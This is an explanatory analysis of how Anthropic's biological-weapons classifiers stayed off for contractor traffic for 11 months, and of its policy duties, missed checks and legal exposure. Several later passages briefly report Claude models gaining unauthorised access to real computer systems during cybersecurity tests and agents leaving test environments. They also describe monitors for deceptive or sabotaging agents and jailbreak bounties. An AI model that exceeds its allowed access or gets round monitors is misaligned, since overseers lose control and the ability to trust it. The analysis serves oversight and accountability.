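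### Whether Anthropic called it noncompliance

Anthropic calls the gap an "issue" in the passages The Next Web quotes. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi reports that Anthropic called the gap noncompliance with the policy or denied that it was.

According to thezvi, the gap appears in section 4.5.8.2.2, within the discussion of the classifiers. The incidents he describes from section 5.2, "Safety Process Failures", include the leaks of written reasoning into training and the unmonitored AI agent that deleted other people's computing jobs, but not the gap. Anthropic may simply have arranged the material by subject, since section 5 covers matters that cut across several kinds of risk, while the gap concerned biological weapons.

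Anthropic's duties under the policy depend on how the gap is classified. If it was noncompliance, the policy has a procedure for investigating it and informing the Board. If it was only a deviation from the safeguards Anthropic had described, Anthropic had to report it in a Risk Report but did not have to decide whether it had broken a rule. The terms "issue" and "process failure" have no special meaning in the policy. An explicit finding on compliance would also help outsiders judge how often Anthropic keeps its commitments. Without one, they would have to compare the facts with several versions of the policy themselves.

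Anthropic was more explicit in its October 2024 review, which listed a fourth shortfall besides the late evaluations, the missing techniques and the changed test. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold margin in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one.

For each shortfall, Anthropic identified the rule, explained why it thought the risk was minimal and described its response. Some responses relaxed the rule. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and the new version of the policy no longer specified a sixfold buffer. The company also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance.

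All four shortfalls were much smaller than the gap. In August 2026 Anthropic gave far more detail about what had gone wrong, and it had fixed the problem by turning the safeguard on, without loosening a requirement. But neither of the two main accounts of the report describes a comparison with the rules like the one from 2024. This may be because version 2.2, which had the most detailed rules on safeguards, had already expired. That doesn't fully explain it, since Anthropic published its 2024 list on the day it replaced the version it had fallen short of.

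### What Anthropic had to do after the discovery

Anthropic found the gap in April 2026, probably just after version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect. Version 3.1's rules on noncompliance were weaker in some respects than those in version 2.2, which was in force for most of the gap. Version 3.4 has the same wording on noncompliance as version 3.1, and the changelog lists no changes to that wording in between.

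| Duty | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Anthropic must investigate potential noncompliance that staff report or that it has "otherwise identified" | Anthropic must investigate promptly when it receives a report |
| Correcting and documenting | Required if the report is substantiated | Correction required if the report is substantiated, documentation in every case |
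| Informing the Board | Prompt notice of noncompliance that poses material risk. Cases with minimal added risk can wait for a quarterly summary | Prompt notice if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Quarterly updates on all reports |
| Informing the public | Anthropic "will" periodically release information on internal reports of potential noncompliance | Anthropic "may" give public notice of substantiated cases with a material safety risk |
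| Reporting changes in safeguards | No Risk Reports | Anthropic must discuss noteworthy deviations in its next Risk Report |

The difference in the first row could have mattered in practice. If an engineer had noticed the misapplied flag, removed it and told their manager, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to investigate, because Anthropic would have identified potential noncompliance. Under version 3.1, the duty to investigate begins when Anthropic receives a report about potential noncompliance with the policy. If everyone involved had treated the flag as a software bug and nobody had filed such a report, the remaining steps would not have been mandatory. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have treated the engineer's message as a report, which would be the more sensible reading, but the text does not require it.

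Version 3.1 also leaves unclear whether its procedure covers breaches of earlier versions. The procedure applies to noncompliance "with this policy", which could mean the Responsible Scaling Policy in all its versions or only the version in force when a report is filed. On the narrower reading, it would not cover a report filed in April 2026 about the nine months under version 2.2, when the case for a breach is clearest. Anthropic's 2024 review supports the broader reading, since it judged past conduct by the rules of the time. The narrower reading would also let Anthropic remove the duty to investigate any undiscovered breach by issuing a new version.

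Staff had more ways to raise a concern by then. Anthropic released a revised policy on reporting noncompliance internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The revision added reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An engineer who was unsure whether the Responsible Scaling Policy covered contractors could have asked without accusing anybody. Anthropic did not specify in its summary of the revision whether an informal inquiry is enough to start the formal investigation.

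### Which steps Anthropic is known to have taken

Some of the required steps are public. Anthropic turned the classifiers on in April, searched the transcripts for misuse, and published an account of the fault and its own reassessment of the risk. These steps cover most of what an investigation, a correction and a written record would involve, whether or not Anthropic formally treated the gap as noncompliance.

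There is no public record of whether anyone filed a report about the gap, whether the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that it was a breach, or when the Board learned of it. The rules suggest that if someone filed a report in April, the Board should have learned of the gap through a quarterly update by about July, even if the investigation was still under way. If no one filed one, the Board should still have learned of the gap around August, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to share each approved Risk Report with it promptly.

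Whether Anthropic had to tell the Board sooner depends on whether the gap posed a material risk. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, which it could cite as a reason to wait for a quarterly update. But after finding the gap, it raised its February rating for the whole category of non-novel weapons, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk immaterial.

The two judgements can both be right if the first is about what contractors did and the second is about what they could have done. A duty to notify directors promptly makes more sense if it depends on what contractors could have done, because a company can't wait for a full search of the transcripts before deciding whether to give notice. In April Anthropic would have known that a very large group had been without a central safeguard for 11 months, but not yet whether anyone had taken advantage. If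 the Board did not hear until the summer, Anthropic probably failed to meet the purpose of the rule, and also its wording if anyone had filed a report.

### The four months before disclosure

About four months passed between the discovery of the gap and its public disclosure. The delay did not break an explicit deadline. Version 3.1 of the policy allowed up to six months between Risk Reports and left any earlier public notice to Anthropic's discretion. Version 2.2 made a firmer promise to release information on potential noncompliance, but it only required Anthropic to do so "periodically".

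Anthropic had several chances to mention the gap sooner. It updated its policy log on 29 April and 26 May to announce new versions of the policy, but neither entry mentions contractors or classifiers. The 29 April entry may have come within days of the discovery, when Anthropic still had little to report, but that is a weaker excuse for the 26 May entry. In June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 that discussed biological risk in detail. There is no sign that the card mentioned the gap, and in August The Next Web presented the gap as a new disclosure.

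Some delay was reasonable. Anthropic needed to fix the fault before telling potential attackers about it, and probably wanted to look for similar faults elsewhere. Searching 133 million exchanges and reading the flagged transcripts would also have taken time, and if Anthropic had announced the fault in April, people would have asked about misuse before it could answer.

Withholding the whole account until August is harder to justify. Once the classifiers were running on contractor traffic, a short notice would have revealed little that an attacker could still use on those platforms. Anthropic hoped its disclosure would lead other developers to check their own systems, and if any of them had the same fault, they lost four months in which they could have found it. Readers of the February Risk Report also continued to rely on its figure of "a few hundred" exempt users outside two large exemptions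 after Anthropic had learned of a much larger group.

Between Risk Reports, the policy requires a new analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. It does not require one when a safeguard turns out to have been missing, although a missing safeguard can also make an earlier assessment wrong.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, could make such delays longer. It lets each Risk Report describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, with no guarantee that later information is complete. The August report used the full 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. If Anthropic had found the gap on 16 July, it could have waited to disclose it until the following report, which might not have appeared until February 2027. The longest permitted delay is therefore about seven months. Anthropic can choose to include later events, as it did in August with another failure,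 the accidental use of harmful example conversations in training.

Anthropic could also have clarified how its policy applies to contractors when it released versions 3.3 and 3.4 after April. In 2024 it had said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". But version 3.3 mainly concerned novel weapons and updates on individual models, and none of the five main changes in version 3.4 concerned human feedback or exemptions from the classifiers. Version 3.4 still mentions contractors only in the recommendation on AI that can automate research.

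### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In the same month that Anthropic found the gap, critics accused it of breaking version 3.0 in another way. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out two possible breaches. Both concern the date of the risk update on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published on 7 April when it announced the model.

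The stronger charge concerns outside access and depends on what counts as public deployment. In its system card, Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment as a reason for the update, which suggests it considered the release public. But the general public still could not use Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic was offering it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in software, and the programme's launch partners had received access weeks earlier. The post argues that if giving the model to about 40 additional organisations counted as public deployment, giving it to the launch partners must have too, so the discussion was late.

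The second charge concerns use inside Anthropic, which began on 24 February. If a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion. The post puts the earliest possible deadline at 25 March. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed such risks, and version 3.0 set no time limit for deciding this. Anthropic had also rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is debatable whether such an increase is significant. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke the first rule, but that it is unclear whether it broke the second.

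Rohin, a commenter who does not work at Anthropic, defended the company on the first charge. He thought "public deployment" most naturally meant that ordinary members of the public could use the model. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should not be allowed this defence, because it had too often made ambiguous commitments and later said people had misunderstood them.

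Rohin's reading fits ordinary usage better, but under it the policy would not cover giving a powerful model to dozens of outside companies. On balance the charge is plausible, mainly because Anthropic itself applied the rule to a limited release.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. It revised the rule in version 3.3, seven weeks after the announcement. The current text compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. It still doesn't define public deployment, and the 30-day period for internal models still starts when Anthropic makes its own determination. As with the gap, Anthropic published many of the facts that critics used but did not say whether it had broken the policy.

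The post says the missed date itself matters little for the risk of catastrophe, but raises the concern that an organisation unable to follow its own checklist on easy questions will probably do worse on hard ones. The gap supports this concern more strongly than the Mythos dispute does, because checking whether the classifiers were running didn't require interpreting an ambiguous term.

### Reactions and later statements

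thezvi was initially sceptical of the Risk Reports and has since changed his mind. He praises Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures that it could have kept to itself, and he found the August report moderately reassuring overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and less openness about them. He also thinks Anthropic was right to make the likelihood of similar mistakes its main worry about the gap.

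His reassurance depends on the disclosed failures being a fair sample. If Anthropic held back worse ones, or published only a few out of many, he would see the report as bad news. Anthropic redacted at least one incident in full from the public version. The Next Web argues that three things would help settle how much trust the report deserves: publishing this incident in some form, an outside review, and evidence that other developers have checked their own safeguards.

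Others also welcomed Anthropic's candour but were troubled by what it revealed. Aaron Scher, whom thezvi quotes, credited Anthropic for releasing information about a different failure, involving harmful example conversations, but wrote that "this is not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence". In both cases, a misconfigured setting had gone unnoticed for a long time.

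Anthropic's best-known statements on biological misuse since August have been about problems other than the contractor gap. Its September misuse report covered customers and resellers, and Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the public bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers since April. It declared this goal complete almost three months ahead of the target date. The system is an improvement, but it would not necessarily expose another fault like the missing classifiers on contractor traffic.

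Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause could give Anthropic time to look for the unknown issues it warned of in August, but slowing general releases would not by itself protect the platforms where contractors work with its models.

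Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, so the wording on contractors and on exemptions from the classifiers had not changed since Anthropic disclosed the gap.

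## Why did internal checks and outside reviewers miss the gap?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic had at least five checks that might have caught the missing classifiers. They mostly examined written arguments or measured how hard the classifiers were to beat. No public evidence shows that any of them tested whether the classifiers were running on contractor traffic.

| Check | What it examined | Did it happen? | Did it test live traffic? |
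|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards decision, May 2025 | A written case that the safeguards met the standard | Yes | No, because Claude Opus 4 had not launched |
| Re-approval of the safeguards, at least yearly | Whether they were still suitable and soundly implemented | No public record, and the first was not due until May 2026 | The policy did not specify |
| Outside compliance review, about yearly | Whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures | No published result found | Unlikely, given the focus on procedure |
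| Bug bounties and red-teaming | How well the classifiers resisted jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, but only where the classifiers were running |
| February 2026 Risk Report | The models, their safeguards and the remaining risk | Yes | Only with test prompts sent through Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own systems |

### Strength and coverage

A jailbreak test measures how often a running classifier lets a dangerous request through, not how many requests never reach it.

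Suppose a classifier blocks 99.7% of the harmful requests it checks, as Anthropic's did in tests before launch, and 1% of traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly across all traffic, the classifier still blocks about 98.7% of them (0.99 × 0.997). But an attacker who knows about the unprotected route will use it every time, and the classifier will block none of those requests, even if its score rises from 99.7% to 99.9%.

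Auditors make a similar distinction between how a company designs a control and whether the control works in practice. Anthropic applied this idea in version 2.2 of its policy, but only to the theft of model weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard required plans for audits, which Anthropic expected to include "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". None of the seven criteria for preventing misuse required a similar audit. If one had, an auditor might have taken a random sample of conversations from every source and checked each for a classifier result, which would have been missing from the contractors' conversations.

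### The launch decision and the yearly re-approval

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer relied on a Safeguards Report when they approved the safeguards in May 2025. The report was partly a forecast, since the policy's glossary says such reports cover the "planned implementation" of safeguards and their "expected effectiveness". Its largest tests used earlier classifiers. Anthropic candidly warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust, but this warning was also about the classifiers' strength rather than which traffic they covered.

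At that stage, the only way to find the fault was to trace how the contractor platforms would connect to the new model. Someone on the team that ran those platforms might have known that their traffic carried the internal-use flag. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to seek comments on the report from internal teams "with visibility into the relevant activities", but Anthropic has not made public which teams it asked.

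Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year and confirm their "sound implementation". This was the policy's closest requirement to a direct check that the safeguards were running. The first re-approval was due by May 2026, a year after launch, but Anthropic replaced the policy in February. Version 3.0 dropped the section on safeguards decisions that had contained this rule, and version 3.4 doesn't require a yearly re-approval either.

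Anthropic might have re-approved the safeguards early, though nothing public suggests that it did. Even a thorough yearly check could have left the fault in place for 12 months, slightly longer than the 11 months it lasted. Risk Reports improve on this by coming out every three to six months, but Anthropic can describe a safeguard in one without testing it on every traffic route.

### The outside compliance review

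In version 2.2, Anthropic also committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's "main procedural commitments", and to doing similar internal reviews more often. Both commitments remain in version 3.4. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of an outside review, and the policy doesn't expressly require it to, so it is unclear whether one took place during the gap.

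The review would probably have missed the fault anyway. A reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote a Safeguards Report, that the two officials approved it and that the Board received it. Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy suggests what such reviews find. All four shortfalls it found concerned capability evaluations, and a careful reader could have spotted them in the test records and the calendar.

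Even a more ambitious reviewer who asked for a list of everyone exempt from the classifiers, to check it against the rule on trusted users, would not have found the contractors on it. Anthropic didn't know they were exempt. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to compare the list with actual traffic, which goes well beyond checking procedure.

### Bounties, red-teaming and leaked keys

Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with larger rewards for those that worked on more questions and got better answers. It first ran the programme on Claude Sonnet 3.7, protected by the new classifiers, then moved it to Opus 4. Participants tested a deployed system, but their task was to beat classifiers that were switched on. The programme gave them no access to the contractor platforms and no reward for finding a route without a classifier.

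More skilled testers would still have missed the gap if Anthropic had given them only a version of Claude with the classifiers running, because they would have learned nothing about the other versions. thezvi observes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, but the same limit would apply to it.

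To catch people getting around the classifiers, Anthropic paid threat intelligence firms to watch for leaked API keys, especially from organisations with exemptions. This was a sensible way to protect the exemptions Anthropic knew about. But it did not know that its data vendors' workers were also exempt, so it could hardly have asked the firms to pay special attention to those vendors.

### A test that would have found the fault

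By February 2026 Anthropic had most of what it needed for a proper coverage test. It kept an inventory of its deployed models and regularly sent test prompts through three cloud systems, but it had not extended these checks to the contractor platforms. For the risk from non-novel weapons, the summary of its February Risk Report mentions only plans to keep monitoring for universal jailbreaks and to work further on access controls for exempt users.

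To run the test, engineers would choose a harmless, meaningless phrase and set the classifiers to block it every time. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file in the same way. The engineers would then list every route to the model, send the phrase through each one, and note whether the answer stopped and whether the system recorded an alert. The first two rows below are invented examples of healthy results. The last row shows what the flag would have produced during the gap.

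| Route | Should it block? | Did it block? | Did it record an alert? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working |
| Vetted laboratory with an exemption | No | No | Yes | Exempt as intended |
| Human feedback platform | Yes | No | No | Classifiers are not running |

The test phrase has to go through an account with the same settings as a real contractor's. If an engineer sent it from an ordinary test account, the classifiers would block it and the platform would seem fine, even if contractor traffic had no classifiers.

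This test has a serious weakness because it covers only the routes on the list. Anthropic had not thought of its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it could easily have left them off. It would help to also compare the number of requests Anthropic's models answered with the number its classifiers scored, and see whether approved exemptions explained the difference. The contractors would have added close to 400,000 unexplained exchanges a day to that difference.

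The first count would have to come from the servers that run the models, since the flag also stopped the classifiers from keeping records. Anthropic would also need to break the numbers down by sender, because its own tests may produce enough unscreened traffic to hide even 400,000 exchanges. Nobody would then have needed to think of contractors in advance to find the gap.

### What outsiders reviewed

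Anthropic consulted two outside organisations, the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, about how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. The consultation helped Anthropic decide what the classifiers should block, but it was not a review of where they ran.

The independent reviews published during and just after the gap concerned other risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. It described the exercise as practice for possible future duties under the policy. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, and none of the three documents was about weapons.

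METR (2026) then reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. On 8 May it published two versions of its review, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated changes to the public version. Outside criticism can evidently lead Anthropic to revise a Risk Report. But Anthropic had already found the gap by then, and METR's review covered a different section.

No outside review of the February report's weapons section appears to have been published, and the policy did not require one. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached its threshold for automating AI research. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate AI research. Since late April 2026, it must also commission a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

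A reviewer of the weapons section might have found the gap by asking how Anthropic had arrived at its figure of "a few hundred" exempt users beyond two large exemptions. The policy allows for such follow-up questions. Staff might have found the contractors if they had checked the traffic to answer, but they would have given the same wrong number if they had gone back to the list of approved exemptions.

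### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power

The Trust gained the power to request a review with version 3.2, on 29 April 2026, the same month Anthropic found the gap. That was too late to use it while the classifiers were off. A review can cover all or part of a Risk Report and can be public or private, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. thezvi and The Next Web both note that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. thezvi would at minimum ask for one next time.

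The August report seems a good candidate for outside review, since Anthropic warned of similar undiscovered issues. However, under its rules, Anthropic looks for reviewers who have experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and understand how such evaluations can mislead. Finding a misapplied flag is closer to ordinary software auditing. Reviewers are also given a report to assess, without guaranteed access to the systems it describes. The Trust could get more from a review by choosing someone who knows how to test controls and asking Anthropic to let them do it.

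In August, Anthropic tried a different kind of review by giving a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its codebase, internal documents and some Slack channels, and asking it whether a draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The ones The Next Web describes concern alignment and redactions, not the classifiers. A model with this access could, in principle, trace which traffic carries the internal-use flag, and do so far more often than a human reviewer. It would need that specific task and more than 24 minutes. Someone outside the company would still have to check its work, because Claude would be assessing safeguards on Claude.

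### Which of the later changes would help

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described changes that followed separate failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. This happened after someone misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The contractor gap had a similar weakness, since one setting removed both the classifiers and their records.

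Anthropic was still building the most relevant change, a set of controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. These controls could prevent a repeat of the gap if they applied to every request marked as internal. But as described, they cover agents run by employees, so they might not cover a contractor's conversation.

Anthropic also now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed. A similar check would work well on human feedback platforms, using a test phrase instead of an escape attempt. But Anthropic does not mention those platforms among its changes, and it does not appear to have published any wider review of its human feedback routes.

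Its expanded monitoring of internal use is less likely to help. The monitors mainly check for agents that deceive users or sabotage work, not for people asking dangerous questions. Before the expansion, according to thezvi's account of the August report, they checked about 0.02% of traffic outside the main categories. At that rate they would have checked around 80 contractor exchanges a day, if they covered contractors at all. thezvi also reports that a METR staff member tested this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Outsiders who can examine the systems directly can find gaps that readers of the report would miss. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review of the cybersecurity incidents, a separate matter from the classifiers.

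The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could bring in such outsiders more regularly. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

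An auditor who sampled real traffic from every route would very probably detect a fault like this one. Reading the policies and interviewing the people responsible for them probably would not reveal it, because in February 2026 those people believed that everyone whose traffic ran without classifiers had passed Anthropic's vetting.

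## Could a regulator treat the gap as a breach of law?

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so a regulator can't fine Anthropic just for breaking it. The regulator would need a law that requires the company to keep such promises or forbids it to mislead people about them. California's SB 53 does both, and it was in force for the last three to four months of the gap. On the public evidence, a case under SB 53 is possible but would be hard to win, and a fine under the European Union's AI Act is very unlikely.

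### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish, "implement" and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

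The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than Anthropic does in some respects. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as one of the causes, but excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

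Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A single penalty is therefore at most 0.2% of the revenue a company must have for the law to cover it. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a platform-wide fault would be one violation or several.

SB 53's rules for deploying a new model probably did not apply to the contractors' access. Under the law, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it, and human feedback work fits that exclusion well. The law still covers the contractors in other ways, because its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model's development and use, and the company's framework has to describe how it manages risk from using its models internally.

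### The framework with legal force

Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it would use the compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Breaking the policy therefore does not automatically breach SB 53.

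An Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also a framework under SB 53, since it fits the law's broad definition of one as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the law requires a company to have a framework that covers ten listed subjects, and Anthropic has publicly named the document it uses to meet that requirement. A court would probably accept that choice.

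Two versions of the compliance framework were in force during the gap, one from 19 December 2025 and one from 2 March 2026. Neither is easy to check now. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, found that Anthropic had withdrawn both from the portal where it publishes the framework, leaving only the version of 24 July 2026. Anthropic's announcement says the original explained its "approach to mitigations" for threats including biological weapons. That description is too general to show whether Anthropic promised to run classifiers on contractor traffic.

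The later changelog doesn't establish whether the wording on safeguards stayed the same throughout. It describes the March revision as a change to the risk tiers, with new tiers for harmful manipulation, and none of its entries mentions classifiers, exemptions or contractors. But developers' accounts of their revisions can be incomplete. Zhu compared eight revisions by several developers with the developers' own accounts, and judged that the accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The exact figure is uncertain, because Claude models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, but it would still be unwise to reconstruct the missing versions from a changelog.

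The answer depends largely on the missing wording. If Anthropic promised that classifiers would screen everyone except vetted users, it failed to comply with its framework from January to April 2026. Good faith might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the violation, because SB 53 excuses honest mistakes only in its rule on false statements. If Anthropic described its safeguards only in general terms, the Attorney General would have to show that leaving out one group of users was inconsistent with the whole approach, which is much harder.

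Anthropic wrote that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. The framework therefore plausibly described something like the ASL-3 protections, though Anthropic's statement doesn't show how specifically. The Attorney General could demand the withdrawn versions. The European Commission's AI Office may already have them, since developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the office each update to their safety framework within five business days.

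### The statement about exempt users

The rule on false statements is a better basis for a case because it doesn't depend on the missing documents. SB 53 forbids a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule also covers statements in documents that the law doesn't require, so it can apply to the February 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic published under its voluntary policy, but not to the May 2025 safeguards report, which predates SB 53.

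Anthropic's claims in that report about vetting and the number of exempt users were false because of the contractors. These claims concerned the management of catastrophic risk, since Anthropic relied on vetting to keep dangerous people away from unprotected models.

It is less certain that the errors were material. The Attorney General would have a strong argument that they were, because Anthropic raised its February risk rating to "low", and a mistake that changes the conclusion of a risk assessment is hard to call trivial. Anthropic could reply that the revised rating is still low and that it found no clearly concerning misuse. But the rule concerns the information a statement gives people, so the absence of harm would not be enough to clear Anthropic.

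Anthropic's best defence is the exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, and good faith seems easy to show on the public evidence.

The main dispute would be over reasonableness. Anthropic could point to its internal reviews and coverage tests, and to the lack of alerts, which made the fault hard to notice. The Attorney General could answer that Anthropic published a specific number of exempt users without comparing it with the traffic that ran without classifiers. Anthropic had also already recognised in May 2025 that an infrastructure failure could take classifiers offline.

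Anthropic probably has the slightly stronger case. Companies commonly rely on their records of approved exemptions, and a court might hesitate to penalise an error the company later corrected publicly. Anthropic's defence would be much weaker if internal messages showed that an engineer had raised the problem before the report came out.

The four months between discovery and disclosure probably add little to a regulator's case, because SB 53 forbids making a false statement but contains no express duty to correct an old one. That case would be stronger if Anthropic had repeated the claim in a new document after finding the gap, since it could no longer have done so in good faith.

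### Whether the gap was a reportable incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

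| Kind of incident | What is known about the gap |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Contractors conversed with the models and had no need of the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | The fault concerned what people could ask, and no model escaped control |
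| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | A misapplied flag turned off the classifiers, without any deception by a model |

The gap fits none of them. The first three require actual harm, so a company can leave a major safeguard off for months without having to report it if no such harm results. If someone later traced an attack back to help a contractor got from Claude, the second row would apply and the 15 days would run from that discovery.

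SB 53 also requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries might have revealed the gap if Anthropic had treated the contractors' work as internal use and assessed it. But a company only has to summarise the assessments it has made.

thezvi describes much of the August Risk Report as information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". As far as incident reporting in California goes, he appears to be right about the gap.

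Anthropic's proposals for a federal law would not have changed this. In June 2026, after it had found the gap but before it disclosed it, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition of critical safety incident very close to the one in California's SB 53. The proposed definition would cover the theft of model weights even if no one were killed or injured, but it would still leave out a safeguard that fails without causing harm. The omission is not evidence that Anthropic wrote the definition with the gap in mind, because the similarity to SB 53 is enough to explain it.

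Two other parts of the proposal might have helped. Developers would have to certify each year that they had complied with their frameworks, and outside evaluators could ask about safeguards. Certification would give someone at Anthropic a reason to check that the classifiers were running everywhere, but it would help only if that person looked beyond the list of approved exemptions.

### The European rules

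As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which broadly means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Providers must test these models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, so they overlap with about eight months of the gap. But models already on the market by then, including Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

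Anthropic signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they meet these duties. Measure 5.1, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits signatories to safety measures that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" and that keep systemic risks acceptable. Collecting human feedback is an ordinary part of a model's lifecycle, so this wording covers the contractors more naturally than the Responsible Scaling Policy's division between users and employees did.

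It is less demanding about which safeguards the contractors should have had. Anthropic could argue that refusal training and stored transcripts were appropriate for a limited group, and that a risk it still rates as "low" is acceptable. But Anthropic never chose those measures for the contractors, which weakens the argument. For models it had not yet released, Anthropic could also cite the AI Act's exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market.

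The duty to report serious incidents probably didn't apply. The AI Act defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The missing classifiers could count as a malfunction, but no such result is known. If there had been one, the Code would have required a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports would have had to include the root cause.

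The biggest obstacle to a European fine is that the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, about four months after Anthropic closed the gap. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties existed earlier, but a company would have strong grounds to challenge a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one.

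The Commission can still ask about the gap. Anthropic disclosed it 12 days after the new powers began and warned that similar faults might exist. A regulator could reasonably ask whether any remained after 2 August, because a fault that continued past then would not raise the same timing problem.

### Official action so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a regulator or legislator has raised the gap, or that anyone has cited it in a lawsuit. Officials have focused much more on the incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and reached real computer systems.

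The US congressman Greg Casar (2026), for example, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, 19 days after the company disclosed the gap, to complain that it had not properly answered his earlier questions about the agents. He objected that the first of the agent incidents had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. He also asked when Anthropic's internal rules require staff to tell leadership and the government about an incident. His letter does not mention the 11-month contractor gap, though the same question would be useful there.

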